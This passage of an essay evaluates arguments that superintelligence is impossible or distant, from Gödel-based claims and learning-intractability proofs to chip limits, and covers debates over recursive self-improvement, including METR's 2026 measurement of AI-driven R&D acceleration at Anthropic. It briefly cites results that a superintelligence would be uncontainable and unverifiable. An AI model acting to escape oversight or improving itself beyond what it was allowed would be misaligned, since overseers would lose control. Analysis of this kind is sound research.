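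People can't prove that their own mathematical beliefs are free of contradictions either. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were plainly true, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this kind of limit in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can consistently agree with it, but nobody concludes that they have a better kind of mind than Lucas.

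Lucas answered the worry about contradictions by arguing that people drop a contradiction when they notice one, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert that 2 + 2 = 5, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. This is a fair description of people, but engineers can also build a program that holds fallible beliefs and revises them when they conflict. Such a program doesn't list the theorems of one fixed, consistent system, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on how often it will be right.

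Alan Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he accepted that every machine will get some questions wrong or never answer them. But he wrote that nobody had proved human minds are free from similar limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. Finding a question that defeats one machine also shows only that machine's limits, since another might answer it correctly. A programmer can build the second machine by adding G to the first one's axioms. The new machine has a new unprovable sentence, but adding that one is just as mechanical.

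Gödel himself said in a 1951 lecture that, given his theorem, either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He hoped for the first but didn't think he had proved it.

Even a sound version of the argument would do little to rule out superintelligence. It would show that no machine is equivalent to a human mind, but it would leave open whether machines could surpass people at designing drugs, breaking into networks or running companies, because none of these requires recognising the Gödel sentence of one's own mind.

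The argument has no implications for ordinary mathematics, because nearly all of it follows from standard axioms that a machine can use as well as a person can. AI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations therefore doesn't refute Lucas, but it does count against Penrose's broader claim that doing mathematics well takes an understanding that computation can't supply. Penrose illustrated that claim with a chess position in which the program Deep Thought captured a rook, opened its own wall of pawns and lost a game that any competent player would have drawn. That blunder showed a weakness of one program, and its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997.

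Gödel's theorem is one of many impossibility results that bear on AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) tabulates them, from undecidability and the no-free-lunch theorems to physical limits on inference. Several entries, under headings such as "uncontainability", "unverifiability" and "unpredictability of superhuman AI", concern control rather than capability. To the extent that those results apply to real machines, they make a superintelligence harder to supervise but no harder to build. That would support the fourth premise of the case for risk without affecting the first.

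### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons that don't depend on Gödel. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they say human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system. They claim that no one can model such a system mathematically well enough for the model to run on a computer and do what the original does. They think engineers would need such a model to build a machine with human-level intelligence, so they conclude that nobody will build such a machine.

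The argument depends on what "complex" means. The solar system is comparatively simple because it has a few large bodies and the same force acts on them at all times, so astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead. A brain is complex because it constantly takes in energy, changes its own structure and reacts to the same event differently in different contexts. New kinds of behaviour keep appearing, so there is no fixed list of variables to put into the equations, and statistics collected in one period may not hold in the next.

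They are probably right that nobody will soon write down equations that predict what a particular brain will do next week. But it is doubtful that this stops anyone from building something equally intelligent. A machine doesn't have to copy a mind to outperform it. Stockfish beats every grandmaster at chess, though its programmers never modelled a grandmaster's brain, and evolution produced brains without any model of them.

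Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas general intelligence must handle situations nobody listed in advance. They think machine learning can't help, because a trained system relies on new cases resembling the examples it learned from, and a complex system keeps producing cases that don't. Machine learning systems do fail on unfamiliar inputs, and this is a real weakness.

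But people also learn from the past and face situations it hasn't prepared them for. No general has a complete mathematical model of a war, and no investor has one of the economy, but some generals and investors do much better than others. A machine's performance should be compared with a person's, and neither has to be perfect. Nobody can predict the weather in detail for long, but a forecaster who is right about the next day's storms 90% of the time is better than one who is right 70% of the time.

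Modern AI also doesn't require anyone to write the equations first. Developers of a language model can start without a theory of conversation. They choose a general-purpose architecture and let a training procedure adjust billions of numbers until the program predicts text well. The program learns its own model of human conversation, and its developers understand only part of it. That may be a reason to worry about the machine, but it doesn't suggest that such a machine can't exist.

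In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that an AGI would have to be able to hold a convincing conversation, and that models produced by machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue in its full generality. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a relevant test in 2025. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was which. They picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona.

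A machine that passes for a person over five minutes might not do so over a year of friendship, so Landgrebe and Smith can still claim that machines cannot converse with full generality. But they expected machine learning to fail at dialogue outside narrow contexts, and by 2026 people were talking to language models about almost anything. Restricting the claim to perfect and unlimited conversation also makes it less relevant to whether machines could be dangerous.

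### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that finding a program with human-like behaviour by learning from data is intractable, so nobody will do it in practice. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her five co-authors don't deny that cognition is a form of computation, and they accept that such a program exists in principle.

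A problem is intractable if solving it takes astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs. Suppose the number of steps a method needs doubles with each bit added to the input. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second can handle a 60-bit input in about a second, but a 100-bit input takes it about 40,000 years. A method whose steps grow with the square of the input's length needs only 10,000 steps for 100 bits. The difficulty that van Rooij and her co-authors claim to have proved is called NP-hardness. Computer scientists generally assume that no efficient method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

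The paper describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution, *D*, of situations paired with the ways people behave in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than a limit *K* that behaves like a person.

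The standard for success is very low. If a program can choose among 1,000 responses to a situation and ten of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, which may shrink as situations become more complicated. In symbols, if *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of suitable ones in situation *s*, the program must choose a suitable one with probability at least |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the situation's description in bits. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as her chance of producing one also shrinks no faster than that.

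Van Rooij and colleagues show that this is hard by connecting it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone supplies strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

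The proof then works by contradiction. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, we could give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour". We could then test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program. If that program beats a coin toss, a pattern exists, and if it doesn't, there is almost certainly none. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Hirahara showed that this is infeasible, so her method can't exist.

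Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepts Hirahara's result but finds a gap in the proof that uses it. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), he points out that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal part of the paper he criticises, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including Hirahara's peculiar strings and labels. A method that learns human behaviour well might be useless on those strings. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

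Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human. Replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them, though machines have done so since 2012. The same argument would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every distribution, which computer scientists have known, roughly, since the 1980s.

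The same mistake is possible with other hard problems. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once is NP-hard in general, but easy when each condition mentions only two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. Likewise, van Rooij and her co-authors would have to show that human behaviour has whatever makes Hirahara's strings hard to learn.

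Van Rooij stresses that the distribution D isn't completely arbitrary, because it must be possible to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition is still far too permissive. It allows, for example, distributions in which each "behaviour" is a scrambled code that nobody could reverse. Human behaviour has a lot of structure: moves in a chess game obey the rules of chess, and photographs contain objects with edges and surfaces. A learning method that favours such patterns from the outset can succeed where a blind search would fail.

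Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, including ones that scramble data, so some human behaviour may be unlearnable. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, nobody without the key can learn to predict the output. But predicting it is a poor test of intelligence, since other people couldn't do it either. A repaired proof would need some unlearnable human behaviour that matters to intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, only that its impossibility remains unproved. In later work, van Rooij and Guest have continued to treat the theorem as established.

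Children's learning is another sign that the proof covers too much. Children learn human behaviour from far fewer examples than a language model sees. They can do this because evolution has prepared them for the patterns they will meet, so they don't need to be able to learn every possible distribution. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, which van Rooij co-wrote, raises a similar puzzle by noting that the general problem of choosing a rational action has intractable cases. People still manage to act in everyday life, presumably because most of the situations they face aren't among the hardest cases. A machine could benefit from the same fact.

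The paper calls existing systems "decoys" and predicts that however much better they get, they will remain "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". The theorem's standard is barely above chance, so a system the theorem applied to would fail to beat chance by any useful margin once situations became complicated. The paper also applies the argument to single abilities such as language.

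Language models provide a fairly direct test. GPT-3 predicts the next fragment of a text from about 50,000 possible fragments, so a random guess would be right about once in 50,000 tries. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared models with people at this task, and even relatively small versions of GPT-3 predicted what people had written better than the human participants did. The task was not trivial, since the preceding text could run to hundreds of words.

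Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that predicting text isn't the same as behaving like a person, and that careful tests keep finding strange mistakes no person would make. But a system that makes such mistakes can still do far better than chance, and the theorem was supposed to rule out even that.

They also say that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. The theorem can't support a date, because it describes how difficulty grows as situations get longer but not the length at which the difficulty becomes overwhelming. That length might be ten words or more words than anyone will ever speak.

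Finally, Dr. Ingenia is trying to match human behaviour, and superintelligence doesn't require that. A program built to find the best chess move doesn't play much like a person, and developers can train it through self-play, without any human games. Even a repaired theorem therefore wouldn't rule out a superhuman machine that isn't at all human-like.

### The physical limits of chips

The remaining argument concerns hardware. Tim Dettmers made it in December 2025 in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025). He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for methods that let people run large models on modest computers. He considers AI useful. A month after the essay appeared, Dettmers (2026) told readers that agents should write more than 90% of their code and text, and disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the essay, mostly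 from his dictation.

His basic principle is that computation is physical. A processor has to fetch data before using them, and the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. For example, chips store data in caches, which are small memories close to the processor. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they are further away. As transistors shrink, arithmetic circuits get cheaper faster than memory does, and memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

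Dettmers argues that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, stopped improving much in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once. One was to represent numbers with 16 bits, then 8, then 4, which leaves few bits to remove. He predicted that better ways of connecting chips in racks would run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thinks the transformer, the design behind most language models, is close to physically optimal, so even a superintelligence could not improve it much. Since each further step of progress needs exponentially more resources, he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

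Dan Fu, a vice-president at Together AI who also teaches at the University of California, San Diego, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. He accepts that the limits are real but thinks AI is far from reaching them, since leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can perform, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their abilities didn't reflect what the newest chips would make possible. Together AI sells computing for AI and benefits if he is right.

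His first point allows for only limited gains. Going from 20% utilisation to 100% would multiply the useful work by five, and nobody will reach 100%. A realistic doubling would be worth having but wouldn't sustain many years of exponential growth. His second point means only that the effects of new hardware take a while to appear. Neither point refutes Dettmers's claim that the present kind of chip will stop improving, but both weaken the claim that progress is about to stop with it.

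A reader named Dirk Bruere commented under Dettmers's essay that it also ignores analogue hardware such as memristors. These can store a number and compute with it in the same place, which might greatly reduce the need to move data. Nobody knows whether they will work well enough at scale. But an argument about graphics processors can't rule them out, and the brain is proof that physics allows far more efficient computers than today's.

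The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling*. They still disagreed about hardware but agreed on much else, including that much of AI's value would come from how people used it. Fu said agents could already help write the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, a task he considered the hardest test of programming skill.

Dettmers makes the most precise forecasts of any of these critics. The first of the two years he gave scaling has passed, and his longer deadline runs to the end of 2027. He also suggested that progress might already be reaching a plateau, but models kept improving through 2026, and AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. Better training methods may account for much of the improvement, so his view of the chips could still be correct.

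His reasons for rejecting AGI are partly about definitions and money. He insists that AGI must include physical work, then says that household robots would learn slowly because data from the physical world are expensive, and that many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. He notes that nobody has built a machine that sews sleeves onto T-shirts, but says one wouldn't be worth much. He may be right that such machines aren't worth building, but that doesn't make them impossible. A system that could do all mental work but couldn't sew would fail his test for AGI and could still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

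The larger problem is that the limits could be above the human level. Physics certainly limits computers, and the people who expect rapid progress mostly agree. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which discusses how AI could speed up its own development, also expects improvements in software, chip technology and chip production to level off eventually. To rule out superintelligence, Dettmers would have to show that they level off at or below the human level.

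He tries to connect the limits to people by arguing that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut couldn't supply enough energy if they were larger. Even if that is true, it explains only why human brains aren't bigger, since a data centre has no such limit.

Years earlier, posting online as tim_dettmers while a doctoral student, he had argued that no silicon computer will ever match the brain's density of computation at about 20 watts, because a computer that dense would overheat and nobody could manufacture it. That may also be true, but it concerns efficiency. A computer can still outthink a brain while using a million times as much power, if somebody is willing to pay for the electricity.

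The amount of hardware needed to match a human brain depends on estimates of the brain's computing power, which vary enormously. Joseph Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform about that many while drawing 700 watts. Dettmers's 2015 estimate was about 10²¹, a million times higher. On his figure, matching one brain would take a million such chips and 700 megawatts. At the 20% utilisation that Fu describes, it would take five million chips and 3.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of three or four large nuclear reactors.

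That would be a very expensive way to match one person, and computing power doesn't guarantee intelligence, since someone still has to find the right program. But the figure combines a pessimistic estimate of the brain's computing power with a four-year-old chip, and the machine would break no law of physics. If Carlsmith's estimate is closer to the truth, the hardware for a human-level mind already fits in a desktop computer.

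## The argument that self-improving AI would soon stall

Superintelligence could be physically possible and still take centuries to build. People who expect it within a few years mostly base that forecast on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Critics argue that this process would soon run into obstacles and slow down. If they are right, the second premise of the case for risk is much weaker, because people would have plenty of time to prepare.

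### Good's argument, step by step

Good put the argument into a few lines in 1965. Written out in full, it goes like this.

1. People build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is a better designer than they are.
3. They managed to design this machine, so a better designer can design a better one.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and can repeat the step.
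5. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth doesn't follow, because Good didn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If the first improvement were 10% and each later one were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever but never become 22% better than the first machine. Or the improvements might stay large but take thirty years each. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and critics dispute that word more than anything else in his argument.

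A weaker form of the process can begin well before Good's machine exists, however, because an AI that is worse than its developers at most of their work can still speed up the rest.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet published the best-known attack on the idea in 2017. He first titled his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

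Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He infers that a better brain achieves little unless its body, surroundings and education improve too, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't by itself speed up a factory.

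Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs experience but asked how much. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and within three days it had surpassed all that people had learned about the game. He also thought that human geniuses were poor evidence of the limits of AI, since nobody has ever had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. In the same way, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets was not evidence that people couldn't reach the Moon.

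He seems right about geniuses, because differences among people show little about what a very different mind could do. The Go example is less convincing. A Go program can play millions of simulated games and immediately learn who won each one, but AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and a lot of chips.

Chollet next argued that civilisation, not any individual, does the inventing. Mind Matters (2018), a news site about AI, quotes him as saying that of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He expected civilisation to eventually produce AI more intelligent than a single person, so he did not deny that superhuman machines are possible. But he thought such an AI would be no more able than a person to design its successor alone, and would instead contribute to a collective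 effort already under way.

Yudkowsky replied that one mind sometimes outperforms a crowd. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online. It is also unclear why an AI would have to work alone. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and give them its code, research papers and chips, so they would resemble a second research community more than a single brain. Chollet could describe this as civilisation improving itself, but the improvement would be just as fast.

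The history of science supports Chollet better. Science improves itself too, because discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown enormously. Yet Chollet judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and that medicine had improved at a steady pace for decades. He concluded that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and that their progress tends to be linear.

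Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science but blamed bureaucracy. He also pointed out that human brains can't copy knowledge from one another, so every new scientist has to start from nothing. His counterexample to linear progress was world GDP, which has grown exponentially because people found ways around one shortage after another.

He granted that bottlenecks exist. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might speed up fifty times instead of a thousand. Chollet had written that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which would mean that faster brains would bring almost no speed-up. That is hard to believe, since somebody has to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results.

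In 2025 Chollet co-founded Ndea, a lab that is trying to build AGI, and he shortened his estimate of how far away AGI is from about ten years to about five. This is compatible with his objection to an explosion, because people could build AGI soon and then see it improve at a steady pace. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview he gave after the essay, he called recursive self-improvement real but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

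### A model of the disagreement

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *I* be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c·Iᵏ

Here *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* describes how much an improvement in AI helps produce the next one. If *k* is 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress, and capability grows in a straight line, as Chollet thinks science does. If *k* is 1, doubling the capability of AI doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Every case in the table starts at *I* = 1, with *c* = 0.1 a year.

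| Years | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 2.50 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 2.90 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

The infinite value in the last column is an artefact of the model. No machine can be infinitely capable, and the equation leaves out energy, chips and time for experiments, which would run short first. But a critic who points this out shows only that the equation fails at some point before year 20, which could be when capability is at 5 or at 5,000.

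The two sides also disagree about where a ceiling lies. Suppose the best human experts are at 10 on this scale. With no ceiling, AI reaches their level after 90 years if *k* is 0, 43 years if 0.5, 23 years if 1 and 14 years if 1.5. A low *k* delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent it. A ceiling at 8 would prevent it whatever *k* is, but a ceiling at 1,000 would still let AI far surpass the best experts. Chollet's essay doesn't address Alexander's point that nobody has shown that the ceiling lies just below the human level.

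The argument is hard to settle by observation. As the first row of the table shows, the four curves are still too close together after five years to distinguish with an imprecise measurement.

The value of *k* also depends on how people measure capability. If *I* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Chollet was counting something like important discoveries and Yudkowsky was counting dollars, so one could see linear progress and the other exponential progress in the same century. We can't tell from either description how fast AI would improve unless we first specify which unit matters.

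### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case for a low *k* in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He criticises the claim that self-improvement would keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he doubts it for several reasons: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run out, and increases in computing power produce less than proportional gains in intelligence.

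His best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling chip density every two years took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Progress need not stall just because each improvement takes more work than the last, since the researchers would be improving too. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 100 weeks, and each doubling makes AI researchers work twice as fast. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 150 weeks and the third 225, so progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as much work, the second takes 75 weeks and the third about 56, so progress speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, which corresponds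 to *k* = 1.

Chips were well on the fast side of that line. The work needed to double chip density rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more work than the one before. If each had also doubled the output of chip researchers, progress would have exploded long ago.

A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make an engineer twice as productive, and Thorstad is right that doubling a machine's computation doesn't double its intelligence in any obvious sense. Chess programs, for example, need exponentially more computation to steadily raise their Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But the rating is itself a kind of logarithm, in which every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating can represent an exponential rise in the odds. The example leaves open how much better a machine with more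 computation becomes at research.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed the same problem by asking what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of the software. Estimates from past research fall below that threshold for the chess program Stockfish and above it for computer vision. Eth and Davidson concluded, with great uncertainty, that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Thorstad can fairly say that this is not the strong evidence he asked for, but it doesn't support confidence in a stall either.

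### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Newport was much more dismissive than Thorstad. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (10 September 2026), Newport argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that AI companies evade the problem by saying their models will solve it. He called this claim a "warmed-over version" of a 1960s trope and a "rhetorical crutch" for discussing science fiction without engaging with technical details.

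He linked to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote, "We are not there yet," and said that such a system is not inevitable. It based its claim that AI was already speeding up AI development partly on its engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

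The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress, since a programmer can write a lot without discovering anything. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made the same point about Anthropic's figure. But using standard economic models, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

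Better evidence came in November, when METR published the results of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work and took no payment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR didn't test them itself.

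METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

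METR also asked what had caused the change. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

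These results have two main weaknesses. The first is that benchmarks cover tasks a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The second is secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress. Chollet and Thorstad would dispute that finding, but Anthropic's redactions include the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

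METR doesn't seem to have simply found what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before. The company must "observe or expect" such a doubling, and it must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of it. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic put the speed-up below two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in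 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Zinner points out that the company didn't identify those models or give a date or size for the acceleration. The announcement is therefore a statement of Anthropic's expectations and doesn't add a second measurement to METR's. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. If that happens again, the warning described in the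 second premise could come late.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment.

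However, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than an index the lab tracks over time. If the index is accurate, a lab can hand most of its coding to AI without speeding up much, as one would expect from Chollet's bottlenecks.

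### Faster research or a feedback loop

AI can speed up AI research without creating a feedback loop. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) draws this distinction in discussing METR's results. If AI doubles the pace of research once, as a better microscope might, and the pace then stays constant, three years produce six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the better models double the pace again each year, the same three years produce 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. In the growth model, a one-off gain raises *c*, while the feedback loop depends on *k*.

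A single year at double speed is consistent with either a stall or continued acceleration. Brinsa reports that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump, but a lasting change would not show that the pace will keep rising. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described only "signs of life" that this might come soon.

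In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the loop is probably stronger than it looks. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment. She starts from the doubled pace and infers how much help the researchers must be getting.

AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, tripling the output takes nine times as much work, because output rises only with the square root of the work. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much. She then raises it to perhaps ten, because the easy ideas are found first and researchers need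 more and more help to keep up the faster pace.

By this reasoning, even a constant doubling requires AI that keeps getting better at research. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She notes that her figure of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, where they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

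But the same figures are also consistent with a stall. Suppose half the time in a typical AI project is spent waiting for chips to finish training runs and experiments, and researchers cannot shorten that wait. Making the researchers twelve times faster at everything else would then speed up the project about 1.8 times, which is close to what METR found. However much faster they became, the project's overall speedup would stay below 2 times.

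The two accounts diverge only when researchers get much more help. If AI made them a hundred times faster, the project with the fixed wait would still run at just under twice its old speed. Under Cotra's assumptions, methods would improve ten times as fast and total progress would be about five and a half times the old rate, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The truth may lie between the two, because researchers who are short of chips can choose smaller or better experiments, but the supply of chips would still matter.

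Newport is right that recursive self-improvement is an idea from the 1960s, and that nobody has yet shown that it can run without people. But he is wrong that its proponents avoid technical detail, since these calculations make assumptions that other researchers can test. METR published its results after he wrote, and they count against treating the whole subject as science fiction, because AI was by then probably doing enough of one company's research to change its pace. He would have a stronger complaint about secrecy, because Anthropic has withheld most of its measurements that could help show whether the speed-up is compounding.

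## The argument that present methods fall short and the danger is distant

AI has mostly been speeding up research on language models. LeCun, Marcus and Newport doubt that these models can lead to superintelligence. If they are right, AI companies may be getting faster at improving systems that can't lead to superintelligence.

Even if present methods fall short, someone could find a better one soon, and LeCun founded a company to look for one. The limits of present methods therefore don't show that it is too early to worry about superintelligence at all, though people often argue that they do.

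### What critics think language models lack

LeCun thinks present methods lack a world model, which predicts how an action would change the world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports the version of this argument that LeCun gave in Seoul in October 2026, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A system can act safely and effectively only if it can predict the consequences of its actions.
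2. A language model predicts the next word instead.
3. Predicting words works for mathematics and programming, where sequences are predictable, but most of the physical world is much less predictable than language.
4. So a machine that understands the physical world will need a different design.

A world model is a function, *f*, that takes the current state of the world, *s*, and a possible action, *a*, and predicts the state that would follow, s′ = f(s, a). A robot putting a full glass on a shelf could use *f* to predict the results of several sequences of movements and choose one that should not spill the contents. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building such models with a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. It predicts a compressed summary of what will happen and leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

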